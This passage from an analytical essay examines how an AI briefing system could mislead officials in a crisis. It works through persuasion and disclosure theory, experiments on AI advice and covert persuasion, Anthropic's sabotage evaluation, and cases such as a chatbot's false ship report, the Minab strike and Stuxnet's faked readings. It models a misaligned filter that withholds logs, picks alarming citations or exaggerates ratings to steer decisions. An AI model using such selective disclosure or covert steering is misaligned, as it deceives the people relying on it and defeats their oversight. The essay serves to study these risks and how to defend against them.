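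All of this assumes commitment, meaning that the filter follows a rule known to the minister even when breaking it would serve its aim better. The assumption fits a prosecutor who must by law disclose evidence, or a ratings agency with a published method. It may fit software with fixed settings, but a misaligned system is unlikely to publish its rule. The calculation is still useful because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication gives the sender more influence over a rational reader. With these numbers, 80% is therefore the limit for any filter that the minister correctly understands. Weaker commitment can reduce the filter's influence. In an example from *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a firm stops taking a central bank's reports at face value once it knows that the bank may not stick to its reporting rule. People also seem able to grasp the theory's logic, since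 Frechette (2017) reports that laboratory subjects learned to exploit commitment and to respond to it.

### Blind trust

The 80% limit disappears if the minister trusts the page and takes a calm one to mean that there is no attack. The filter can then show the calm page every evening, and the minister will stand down every time, ignoring all 60 attacks instead of 40. A rational reader's estimates of the probability of attack must average 0.6, but a trusting reader's can be zero every evening, however often attacks occur. The filter can also make a trusting minister disconnect every time by always showing the alarm page, even if attacks are rare.

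Suspecting the filter may not help much if the minister underestimates how much it hides. Suppose the minister believes that it hides 30% of attacks when it really hides all of them. The minister then calculates the probability of an attack after a calm page as 18/58, or about 31%, and stands down every time. Repeated attacks after calm pages would eventually expose the mistake, but a minister may face only one or two such evenings in a career.

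Briefings often go to many people, some more sceptical than others. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) studies a sender whose audience includes people who take messages literally and people who decode them. Suppose an AI rates the severity of the blackout for control rooms across the country, on a scale with no fixed definitions and no top. Half the rooms take the rating literally, and the other half know that it is always four points too high. The true severity is 4, but the system aims for an average response suited to a 6, so it reports 8. The trusting rooms prepare for 8, the others prepare for 4, and the average is 6. Kartik and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, such a sender can get exactly the average response it wants, even though the sophisticated readers learn the truth. The sceptics are therefore protected, but the sender compensates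 for them by exaggerating more, which misleads everyone else further.

### When readers treat silence as bad news

However, two papers from 1981 show that a sender who can keep quiet but cannot lie may end up disclosing everything. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. If the seller says "at least six", buyers conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, they conclude the box is empty. Any seller with at least one apple therefore does better by giving the number. Economists call this unravelling, because each seller who discloses makes buyers think worse of those who stay silent.

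Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who may conceal any of several pieces of data about a product but may not misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman gains nothing by withholding it.

To apply the result to the blackout, suppose the minister knows that the AI has the local logs and that it leans towards alarm. If the briefing doesn't mention the logs, the minister can conclude that they show no attack. Leaving them out then has the same effect as including them, so selective reporting doesn't mislead the minister.

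The minister must know that the AI has the logs to draw that conclusion. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2017) shows that full disclosure breaks down when readers cannot tell whether the sender has any news. A company with bad news can then keep quiet and look like one with no news. Early in a crisis, reports arrive late or not at all, so silence often has an innocent explanation.

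In the grid example, the minister's response to a page without logs depends on how likely the logs are to have arrived. An attack is again real with probability 0.6 and the minister's threshold for cutting the links is 0.5, but the filter now aims for disconnection. The logs would settle whether there is an attack or a fault, and the filter includes them only if they show an attack. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the logs have arrived. Over 100 evenings, the page doesn't mention them on 6 of the 60 evenings with an attack and on all 40 with a fault. The probability of an attack when they aren't mentioned is therefore 13%, and the minister stands down. If the chance that the logs have arrived is only 30%, the page doesn't mention them on 42 evenings with an attack and 40 with a fault. The probability of an attack is then 51%, so the minister cuts the links. On 12 of those 82 evenings,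 the filter had logs showing a fault, which would have prevented the order.

Even a system that mostly shares the minister's aims may withhold information. In the model by Hummel and colleagues, a manager who only wants a high share price hides extremely bad news and discloses moderately bad news, while a manager whose interests roughly match those of investors does the reverse. Hummel and colleagues also prove that if the news has no limit in the direction the sender wants to hide, the sender will not disclose everything, even when everyone knows the sender is informed. A minister facing a filter that plays down damage may therefore have no worst case to assume, unlike a buyer who isn't told how many apples are in a box and can assume it is empty.

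To infer anything from an omission, readers must also know what kinds of report could exist and which way the sender is biased. Grossman's buyers can see the box and know that the seller wants a high price. The minister has no reason to expect a maintenance note, so cannot infer anything from its absence. And a minister who doesn't know whether the system tends to alarm or reassure cannot tell what its omission of the logs implies.

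Lying must also be impossible or reliably punished. Grossman considers claims that a buyer can check for free after the sale, such as the weight of a diamond, backed by a warranty that lets the buyer return the diamond. A minister can check the logs the next morning but cannot undo a night in which operators had no remote control of the grid. It is also unclear what penalty would deter an AI system the way a refund deters a jeweller.

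Even if the minister knows that the AI has all 4,000 reports, there is no time to read them. Milgrom analyses this case too. If the buyer can take in only a limited number of the salesman's facts, there is an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing strategy alone, in which the salesman always shows the most favourable ones. A buyer who understands this will discount them but still never learns the rest. Suppose that, during an ordinary technical fault, one report in a hundred happens to look like a sign of an attack. About 40 of the 4,000 reports would look that way, more than enough to fill the briefing's 12 citations. Twelve alarming citations would be almost no evidence of an attack, but they would look like strong evidence to a minister who didn't know how the system had chosen them.

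Finally, the result depends on readers being suspicious enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many readers were not suspicious enough about what was withheld unless they got repeated feedback. Ministers and control-room operators rarely get such feedback on national emergencies.

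## How strongly do AI summaries and advice move the people who read them?

The harm from slanted AI text depends on how far people follow it. Nobody has tested this on ministers, so the evidence comes from shoppers, students, voters and army cadets. In most of these experiments, AI text changed what people believed or chose, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the setting. In one study, the effect was about 1 percentage point in one condition and 21 in another.

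### Summaries that come first

In the experiment most like a briefing, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026, *First Impressions*) showed 278 American adults four products from Amazon: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Each person read the seller's description, then either an AI summary of the customer reviews or four of the reviews, then whichever they had not yet seen. They rated the product on a five-point scale after each step. The researchers used Amazon's real AI summaries and reversed the judgements by hand, changing a camera's autofocus from fast to slow, for example, but keeping most of the other wording.

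On average, a summary moved ratings 0.64 points in its own direction. The study's estimates imply that a negative summary read before the reviews moved ratings by about 1.5 points, while a positive one read afterwards moved them by less than 0.2. Part of that gap may come from the rating scale, since people who already liked a product had little room to rate it higher. If the pattern holds in a blackout, an alarming first summary would have more effect than a reassuring one.

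The reviews moved people about equally whether they read them before or after the summary, and when the two disagreed, people sided with the reviews. Reading the source material therefore corrected a bad summary. But the shoppers had only four reviews to read, while the minister's staff have 4,000 reports, so the minister will often see only the summary. Disagreement between the sources also served as a warning, which someone who reads only the summary doesn't get. About 89% of answers said the information was sufficient when the summary and reviews agreed, compared with 81% when they conflicted.

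People also misjudged what had influenced them. They ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it had the larger effect on their ratings in 27% to 28%. An official may sincerely describe an AI summary as only background and still have formed a view from it. The experiment was far removed from a crisis decision about substations, though. Participants were choosing products such as garbage bags for an imaginary friend, and the reversed summaries were blunter than a real slanted briefing would be.

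### Advice that is wrong

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) measured how mistaken AI advice affects people's answers. Across three experiments, 1,372 participants attempted reasoning puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others wrongly. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when its answer was right, and 15 points less accurate when its answer was wrong. With faulty advice, people got about 31% of the puzzles right, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

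If these figures are taken at face value, the chatbot helps on average as long as it is right more than 37.5% of the time. If the same effects held for a briefing system that was right 95 evenings out of 100, it would raise officials' average accuracy by 23 percentage points but make them less accurate on the other five evenings. An agency that looked only at the average would have good reason to keep the system, even if the emergencies fell on those five evenings.

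The second experiment involved 485 people, half of whom had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The time limit hurt performance. Correct advice made up for some of the loss, but faulty advice still reduced accuracy. In the third, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them immediately whether they were right. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that people became far more likely to override bad advice, though according to the preprint, faulty advice still reduced accuracy. Because the experiment combined payment and feedback, it can't show which of them helped. Ministers have an incentive to decide correctly, but they rarely get such feedback.

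Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested the effect of feedback separately. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI for up to five minutes each. For some participants the AI always argued for the right answer, and for others it always argued for the wrong one. Participants who got feedback, in the form of the correct answer after each conversation, trusted the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the unreliable AI persuaded people 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, with no dependable difference between the two. Trust usually started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

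The questions were deliberately hard. Students in a trial run got 47% of them right, no better than guessing. An experienced grid operator would know far more about circuit breakers than those students knew about physics puzzles, but early in a crisis even experts may have little idea what caused it. Jones and colleagues also found that a conversation with the AI persuaded people much more than a bare statement of its answer. An ambassador who questions an AI system before a meeting may therefore be easier to mislead than one who reads a printed page, even though questioning a source feels more careful.

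In the first hours of a blackout, often nobody knows whether it is an attack. AI advice may make people less willing to say so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice was wrong and participants had a financial incentive to be accurate.

### Models told to mislead

In those experiments, the AI gave wrong answers to questions people could have answered themselves. Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) describes an earlier test closer to the minister's position. Participants made fictional business decisions using more information than they could absorb without an AI model's help. The researchers instructed some versions of the model to steer people towards the wrong decision without arousing suspicion, and varied how hard each version tried. A control version didn't try to influence anyone.

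People who worked with the most aggressive version chose correctly less often than the control group. The subtler versions had no statistically significant effect. The aggressive version also made people more suspicious, and many noticed the attempt to manipulate them or discovered it when they checked the model's work. Others accepted its advice without question, so Anthropic suggested that apathy or excessive trust could explain the bad decisions just as well as skilled manipulation.

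The test was small, and its models are now two years old. It found that steering strong enough to influence participants was also easier for them to detect. But they could detect it only because they had the documents and time to look at them, and an official reading a briefing in a crisis has little time.

Two later experiments tried other settings, though neither is about a fast-moving emergency. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) covers public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India, with real stakes for some choices. It separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how well those tactics work. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), people discussed a fictional everyday situation with an AI adviser that had a hidden incentive.

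### One conversation against eight weeks

Two results from 2026 seem to contradict each other. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was better at changing minds than some of the best human persuaders available. The four experiments included 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The AI moved ratings about 13 points more than a chat about something else did. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved them about 8 points more, although they had chosen the issues and researched them for weeks.

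The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and was as persuasive as champion debaters who had been through extra coaching, but no more so. A one-page briefing imposes a similar limit on length.

People also seemed unable to tell which claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's feeling that the other side had lied or made things up. The effects extended to behaviour. When people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

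Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion in everyday use by giving 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's version argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert campaign moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 percentage points.

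These results are compatible because the covert chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and never with 40% of its users. A system that briefs people on a blackout doesn't face this obstacle, because the whole briefing is about the blackout. But lack of exposure doesn't explain everything. Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on people who did receive the covert argument at 0.068 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread), compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. The covert mentions had a median length of 54 words per conversation, which was probably too short to persuade many people.

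A side test in the same study was more like a briefing. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either gave a balanced account or stressed the benefits. The slanted version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, nearly half as much as the open conversation about basic income. Three weeks later, the effect was 0.101. The comparison is rough because the topics differ, but it suggests that a slant moves opinion much more when people have come to the AI for that subject.

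There was a trade-off between influence and suspicion here too, but the suspicion did little to protect people. Users of the covert chatbot rated it slightly more biased than the control group did theirs (by 0.12 points on a five-point scale) and were a little less willing to keep using it. People in the open conversation noticed far more persuasion and bias but still changed their minds. Some users will leave a company's chatbot if it irritates them, but a ministry can't easily change its briefing system during an emergency.

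### Opinions and unfolding facts

Most of this persuasion research concerns opinions about policy. Someone asked about basic income already has views on work and taxes, and will hear other arguments about it elsewhere. A minister's belief about a blackout may be easier to influence, because two hours into the blackout the minister has no settled view and has heard no competing account.

Persuasion also needs to last only until the decision is made. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from about 13 points to 2. That fading matters for an election next year, but not for an order the minister must give within the hour. Even a modest shift can change the decision if the minister is close to the threshold. With the 50% threshold from the earlier example, lowering the minister's estimate of an attack from 60% to 49% reverses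 the order, but the same 11-point drop from 90% doesn't. Average shifts in a survey therefore can't show how often decisions would flip, because that depends on how close people were to the threshold.

Facts are better protected than opinions because someone can check them, though perhaps not before the deadline. But the questions in Jones and colleagues' experiments also had correct answers, and arguing for the truth made the AI more persuasive only when people were already confident.

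### Trained operators

Officials and control-room staff have training that shoppers and students lack, and researchers have studied whether it protects them from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. This bias can lead people to act on a wrong output (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission).

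The largest experiment in a military setting is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an adversary. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. They were more likely to do so if told the adviser had been tested extensively. Their bias towards the AI also varied with their experience of the technology, in a pattern resembling the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident.

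Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer from the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and skill at the task. Before adjustment, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether right or wrong, and civilians did so in 9.0%.

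Kahn and colleagues' figure for how often both groups rejected correct AI advice, about 45% of trials, is probably misleading. It would mean that distrust was a bigger problem than trust, but it seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the AI and who had nothing to change, because the number of trials matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice.

The cadets' result is the best evidence that training helps, but it isn't proof, because cadets differ from civilians in many other ways and took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. The cadets also changed their answers more often when researchers told them the adviser was well tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they said it was still in testing (4.6%). This is sensible if the description is true, but a briefing system that someone had tampered with after its tests would still be described as well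 tested.

Two features of the task limit how far its results apply to briefings. The cadets could look at the aircraft themselves, while a minister reading a briefing has no such direct view of events. The experiment also measured only errors of commission, because participants could not reconsider an answer unless they received advice. A reassuring briefing that leaves out signs of an attack could instead cause an error of omission, in which the reader fails to act. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. If so, improving a briefing system could make its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

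### Habits of thought

These experiments last from a few minutes to a few weeks. In June 2026, Debora Pfaff, an associate professor at the US National Intelligence University, considered the longer-term effects on intelligence analysts. She argues that earlier technology mostly gave analysts more data, while generative AI becomes part of their reasoning, influencing how they frame a problem and which explanations they consider before they reach a conclusion. Its confident prose may lead them to give its judgements too much weight, and under time pressure they may accept those judgements uncritically. Over time, she expects analysts to drift towards mainstream interpretations, and junior staff to learn less because they spend less time working through problems with mentors.

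The shopping experiment supports the part about framing, since a summary influenced people much more when they read it before the evidence. Cheng and Houben (2026), in *Who's Sense is This?*, raise a similar concern about criminal investigations, where an AI might link clues into a story before investigators have formed their own view. They cite research in which early insights from human colleagues narrowed people's attention in this way, but offer no experiment with AI. A human analyst's first draft can have the same effect, so the relevant comparison is between an AI's first draft and a colleague's.

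Good evidence also supports Pfaff's point about excessive weight. Shaw and Nave's participants followed wrong answers and became more confident, and in one of Jones and colleagues' experiments people trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. The cadets' results are evidence against the claim that trained professionals will defer as readily as the public. Shaw and Nave also found that people who enjoy thinking problems through resisted faulty advice better, and intelligence agencies presumably employ many such people.

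None of these experiments tests whether analysts lose skills, learn less from mentors or start to think alike. The nearest evidence is endoscopy research, cited by Shaw and Nave, in which doctors who had repeatedly relied on AI became worse at finding problems without it. Analysts might lose skill in the same way, but their missed interpretations would be harder to count than missed diagnoses.

### The missing experiment

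In their review *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems*, Allred, Richardson and colleagues (2025) find that studies of misleading information usually test whether people can tell true statements from false ones, and less often what they do afterwards. They add that such studies lack real-world context and consequences, and that researchers have given little attention to true information that someone uses to cause harm. For example, a minister who marked every sentence on the blackout page as true would get full marks on the usual test but might still cut the links.

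No study has measured how senior officials respond, with real stakes, to an AI summariser that secretly slants what it selects. Anthropic's test included hidden steering and information overload, but the decisions were fictional business ones. The West Point experiment tested future officers under short deadlines, but each adviser gave a single recommendation about a picture. Hackenburg and colleagues used real money, but at most £1 per person.

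It is hard to say whether the missing conditions would make people easier or harder to mislead. Senior officials have experience, staff who can make phone calls and a reputation to protect, which should make them harder to mislead than a student with a physics puzzle. But they also have less time and often can't see the events for themselves. A government could test this by running a crisis exercise in which two groups of officials face the same 4,000 reports, one with a fair summary and the other with a slanted one. The researchers would then count how many officials in each group cut the links, and how many first asked whether anything had changed at the substations that afternoon.

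## What has happened when responders were shown a wrong picture?

Real emergencies are the nearest substitute for that exercise. In the five cases below, investigators, historians or reporters later worked out, at least roughly, both what was happening and what information the people in charge had. Two of the cases involve modern AI, but none involved a misaligned AI. All five eventually became public, so they can't show how often a wrong picture goes unnoticed or how often someone quietly corrects one in time.

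### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with it. Two of the four said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two said military planes were in the air, according to a passage of the CNN story reprinted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026).

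The report was wrong about the cargo. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot "fused together open-source intelligence with secret signals intelligence", in CNN's words as quoted in Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), and concluded that the cargo was nuclear. A conclusion reached this way is hard to check against any one source, as with the merged sentence about the engineer and the security firm.

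The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. The format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product, according to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*.

A standard format is evidence of a report's quality only if producing it takes work. An analyst who writes a report by hand has to set out what each source said and how far to trust it, and may discover in the process that the sources don't support the conclusion. Readers can reasonably infer that this work was done when an analyst wrote the report. But a drafting model can produce the same report from the conclusion alone, without anyone rechecking the sources.

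This could make a large difference. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a unit's analysts have 100 suspicions about ships, of which 20 are right. When they write these up by hand, they go back to the manifests and drop 70 of the 80 wrong ones. Commanders then receive 30 reports, 20 of them right, and learn that a report in this format is right about two times in three. If AI writes up every suspicion, commanders receive 100 reports that look the same as before, but the chance that a given report is right has fallen from 67% to 20%.

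The claim rested on one answer from one chatbot. The second use of AI formatted the finding without checking it. Someone who knew only that the report had involved two AI steps and an analyst might have mistakenly counted three checks.

Commanders received a report formatted like any other and treated it as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. The error went unnoticed from the analyst's first question until just before the planned boarding, when officials went back to the underlying intelligence. They found that AI had helped to produce the report and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation. The report's format had given earlier readers no reason to check the intelligence behind it.

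The many retellings of this story all come from CNN's four anonymous sources, and neither the command nor the Pentagon commented to CNN. One source said the episode "almost started a war", but that is a judgement about how China would have responded, and a boarding might have led only to a diplomatic protest. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. An inspection in a Saudi port found none, and the dispute stayed diplomatic.

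The *Yinhe* case also shows that American intelligence could be wrong about a Chinese ship's cargo long before chatbots existed. AI may have changed how quickly and how often such mistakes reach a commander. TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* reports that analysts are under growing pressure to use AI to produce reports faster. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the armed services have no joint guidelines for catching them. The chatbot seems to have hallucinated, and nothing in the accounts suggests that it had any aim of its own. It isn't known whether it was a commercial or a government product.

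### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh, a primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Reported death tolls range from 150 to 175, including at least 123 children. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The newsletter is partisan and its headline overstates the findings, which were that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed.

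凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays US coverage, gives the most useful detail on how the record went wrong. Years earlier, American intelligence had identified the Minab site as a military facility. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. US analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. The US government therefore had the correct information for more than six years, but it did not enter the reporting chain that led to the strike. The maintenance note in the grid example was also overlooked, although in that case the AI received the note and ranked it too low. The Minab note seems never to have reached the main database.

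AI reportedly played a narrower role than many headlines suggest. US Central Command, which directed the operation, used the Maven Smart System, a battlefield intelligence platform made by the software company Palantir. Officials said some of the command's staff relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on potential targets. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence.

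If both accounts are accurate, the staff were counting on a check that nobody had agreed to perform. If Maven had no function for flagging old records, then the staff, unlike Grossman's apple buyers, could learn nothing from silence, and the absence of a warning was no evidence that the record was current.

Anthropic's position is less definite. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, the company's Claude model had played in the strike. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, and TechSpot describes Claude as central to the opening strikes of the war, but that is little evidence about one building among thousands of targets. If Anthropic doesn't know what Claude did, it can't say whether the model repeated an old record, misread a newer one or never handled the file.

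How much AI contributed is unsettled because it isn't publicly known whether software or a person proposed the school as a target, whether Maven had access to any image that contradicted the record, or whether Claude processed it. It is also unclear whether analysts working by hand would have caught the mistake. More of them might have looked at a recent photograph, but the stale record existed before Maven displayed it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Pentagon's Maven project, told the LA Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. He also said that the targeting profession had withered over two decades, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

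Nobody is known to have caught the error before the missiles landed. Some people in the Pentagon knew within hours that the United States was responsible, but the government had not publicly admitted it by September. The military opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members who had taken part, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) reported that the case had then stayed with a military command for months while leaders held off on ordering the standard review of the intelligence. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported the lawmakers' demand that same week. The Pentagon had still not released its review when Bloomberg described the findings in September.

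The public account of Minab therefore comes from leaks by officials, some of whom may prefer to blame a machine or a supplier rather than a colleague. Even so, the case shows that an AI intermediary can give a commander a wrong picture just by accurately displaying a seven-year-old record, especially if old and new records look alike on the display.

### The alarms that stopped in Ohio

Grid operators in Ohio also took silence to mean that nothing was wrong in August 2003, and there are much better records of what they saw and said. FirstEnergy, a utility, ran its part of the grid from a control room in Akron. At 2:14 p.m. on 14 August, the alarm software there failed without any warning that it had stopped working. The US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, a joint government inquiry, reconstructed the next two hours in its 2004 final report.

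Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines failed after sagging into trees. Each failure pushed more current onto the remaining lines. The operators should have received an alarm for each failure but received none. Their screens still displayed readings from the grid, though these were sometimes slow to refresh. An operator could have found the dead lines by checking the readings, but had no particular reason to check without an alarm.

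Other people knew parts of the truth. The computers had automatically paged FirstEnergy's IT staff, who restarted the main server at 3:08 and saw that it was running. They did not ask the control room whether the alarms were working again, and the operators didn't know the alarms had failed. American Electric Power, a neighbouring utility, phoned at 2:32 about a shared line that had briefly tripped. It called back at 3:19, after confirming the fault with equipment at its own end. FirstEnergy's operator replied that they saw no problem because there had been no alarms.

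The operator was weighing one caller's report against an alarm system that had always signaled faults before, so trusting the system would have been sensible on almost any other afternoon. The only evidence against the report was that no alarm had sounded, which would also have been the case if the alarm software had failed. Nobody in the room could tell whether it had failed without testing the alarms.

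The Midwest Independent System Operator, the regional body that was supposed to watch over utilities like FirstEnergy, also had an outdated picture of the network. It used a program that estimated the state of the whole network every few minutes, but someone had switched off the automatic updates that afternoon to correct an error and forgotten to switch them back on. The mistake was unrelated to the fault in Akron, but it left the organisation best placed to notice that fault unable to do so.

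At 3:42, after more calls from outside, an operator told the IT staff that people were reporting failures and nothing was updating on the computers. By then, the operators had believed for about 88 minutes, since the loss of the alarms, that nothing was wrong. They had 24 minutes left before another major line failed at 4:06, and after that the collapse spread too fast for anyone to stop it. It cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The task force concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron.

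The alarm failure was only one cause of the blackout. The task force also blamed FirstEnergy for not trimming the trees and for understanding its own network poorly, so working alarms might not have prevented it. The alarms failed because of a software bug, not an intent to deceive, but the failure misled the operators in the same way that a filter showing a calm page every evening would mislead a trusting minister.

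People can also be slow to abandon a wrong picture after somebody contradicts it. During a Houthi attack in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* mistook an American fighter jet for an incoming anti-ship missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. They fired at two friendly jets between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., hitting one and narrowly missing the other, and targeted a third without firing, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*.

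The strike group's legal officer was the first person outside the cruiser to notice, seeing "blue tracks", the marking for friendly forces, on a contact that others had treated as a missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, according to the Navy investigation quoted in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*. The officials who reread the report on the Chinese ship could cancel the boarding because no one had acted yet, but the correction reached the *Gettysburg* when the missiles were already in the air.

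### Normal readings at Natanz

Stuxnet was a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz while making the plant appear to work normally. Many researchers and journalists attribute it to the United States and Israel, although neither has acknowledged it. It is the only one of the five cases in which software was designed to hide the truth.

The plant enriched uranium in centrifuges, which fail if the gas pressure inside them rises too far. Sensors measured the pressure, small industrial computers called controllers read the sensors and worked the valves, and operators in the control room saw what the controllers passed on. *To Kill a Centrifuge*, a 2013 analysis by the industrial control security specialist Ralph Langner, explains how an early version of Stuxnet exploited this arrangement.

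The worm first recorded 21 seconds of ordinary sensor values from the controllers. It then closed valves so that gas built up in the centrifuges, and replayed the recording in a loop for as long as the attack ran. The operators saw steady, healthy readings. The automatic alarm routines took their data from the same controllers and received the same false readings, so an operator who suspected the display would not have exposed the deception by checking the alarms.

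Stuxnet also defeated a more technical check. Engineers normally inspect a controller's program by reading it on an ordinary computer. Stuxnet had infected those computers too, and when an engineer asked to see the program, the worm returned the original version without the malicious code.

Langner argues that the attackers could have destroyed many centrifuges at once but chose to wear them out gradually, because a sudden catastrophe would have led Iran to look for sabotage. Centrifuges of this type often broke anyway, so engineers could blame bad parts or their own mistakes. A later version of the worm attacked by changing the rotors' speed. The plant replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009. Outside analysts think Stuxnet may have been the cause, but the number it destroyed is uncertain.

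The false picture may have lasted for years, since the security company Symantec traced the earliest known version of the worm to 2007. People outside Natanz eventually exposed it. In June 2010, a small antivirus company in Belarus found an unfamiliar program while helping an Iranian customer whose computers kept restarting. Specialists in several countries needed months more to work out its purpose. The centrifuge readings had not revealed the worm, which was found because it had spread to computers whose owners had no reason to monitor centrifuges.

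Natanz resembles the problem of a misaligned AI intermediary more closely than the Ohio blackout does. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that making an unreliable system more capable tends to improve its results, whereas making a misaligned one more capable may only make it better at pursuing the wrong objective. A misaligned system's errors are also more likely to compound, because they all push in the same direction, and the system may work against attempts to correct it.

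Stuxnet fits that description, except that it pursued exactly the objective its makers wanted. Its false readings, its clean copy of the program and its restraint all served a single purpose, and each made the others harder to discover. The effects of a bug like the one in Akron aren't coordinated in this way. That bug silenced the alarms but left the other readings on the screens, and it did nothing to stop a neighbouring utility from calling.

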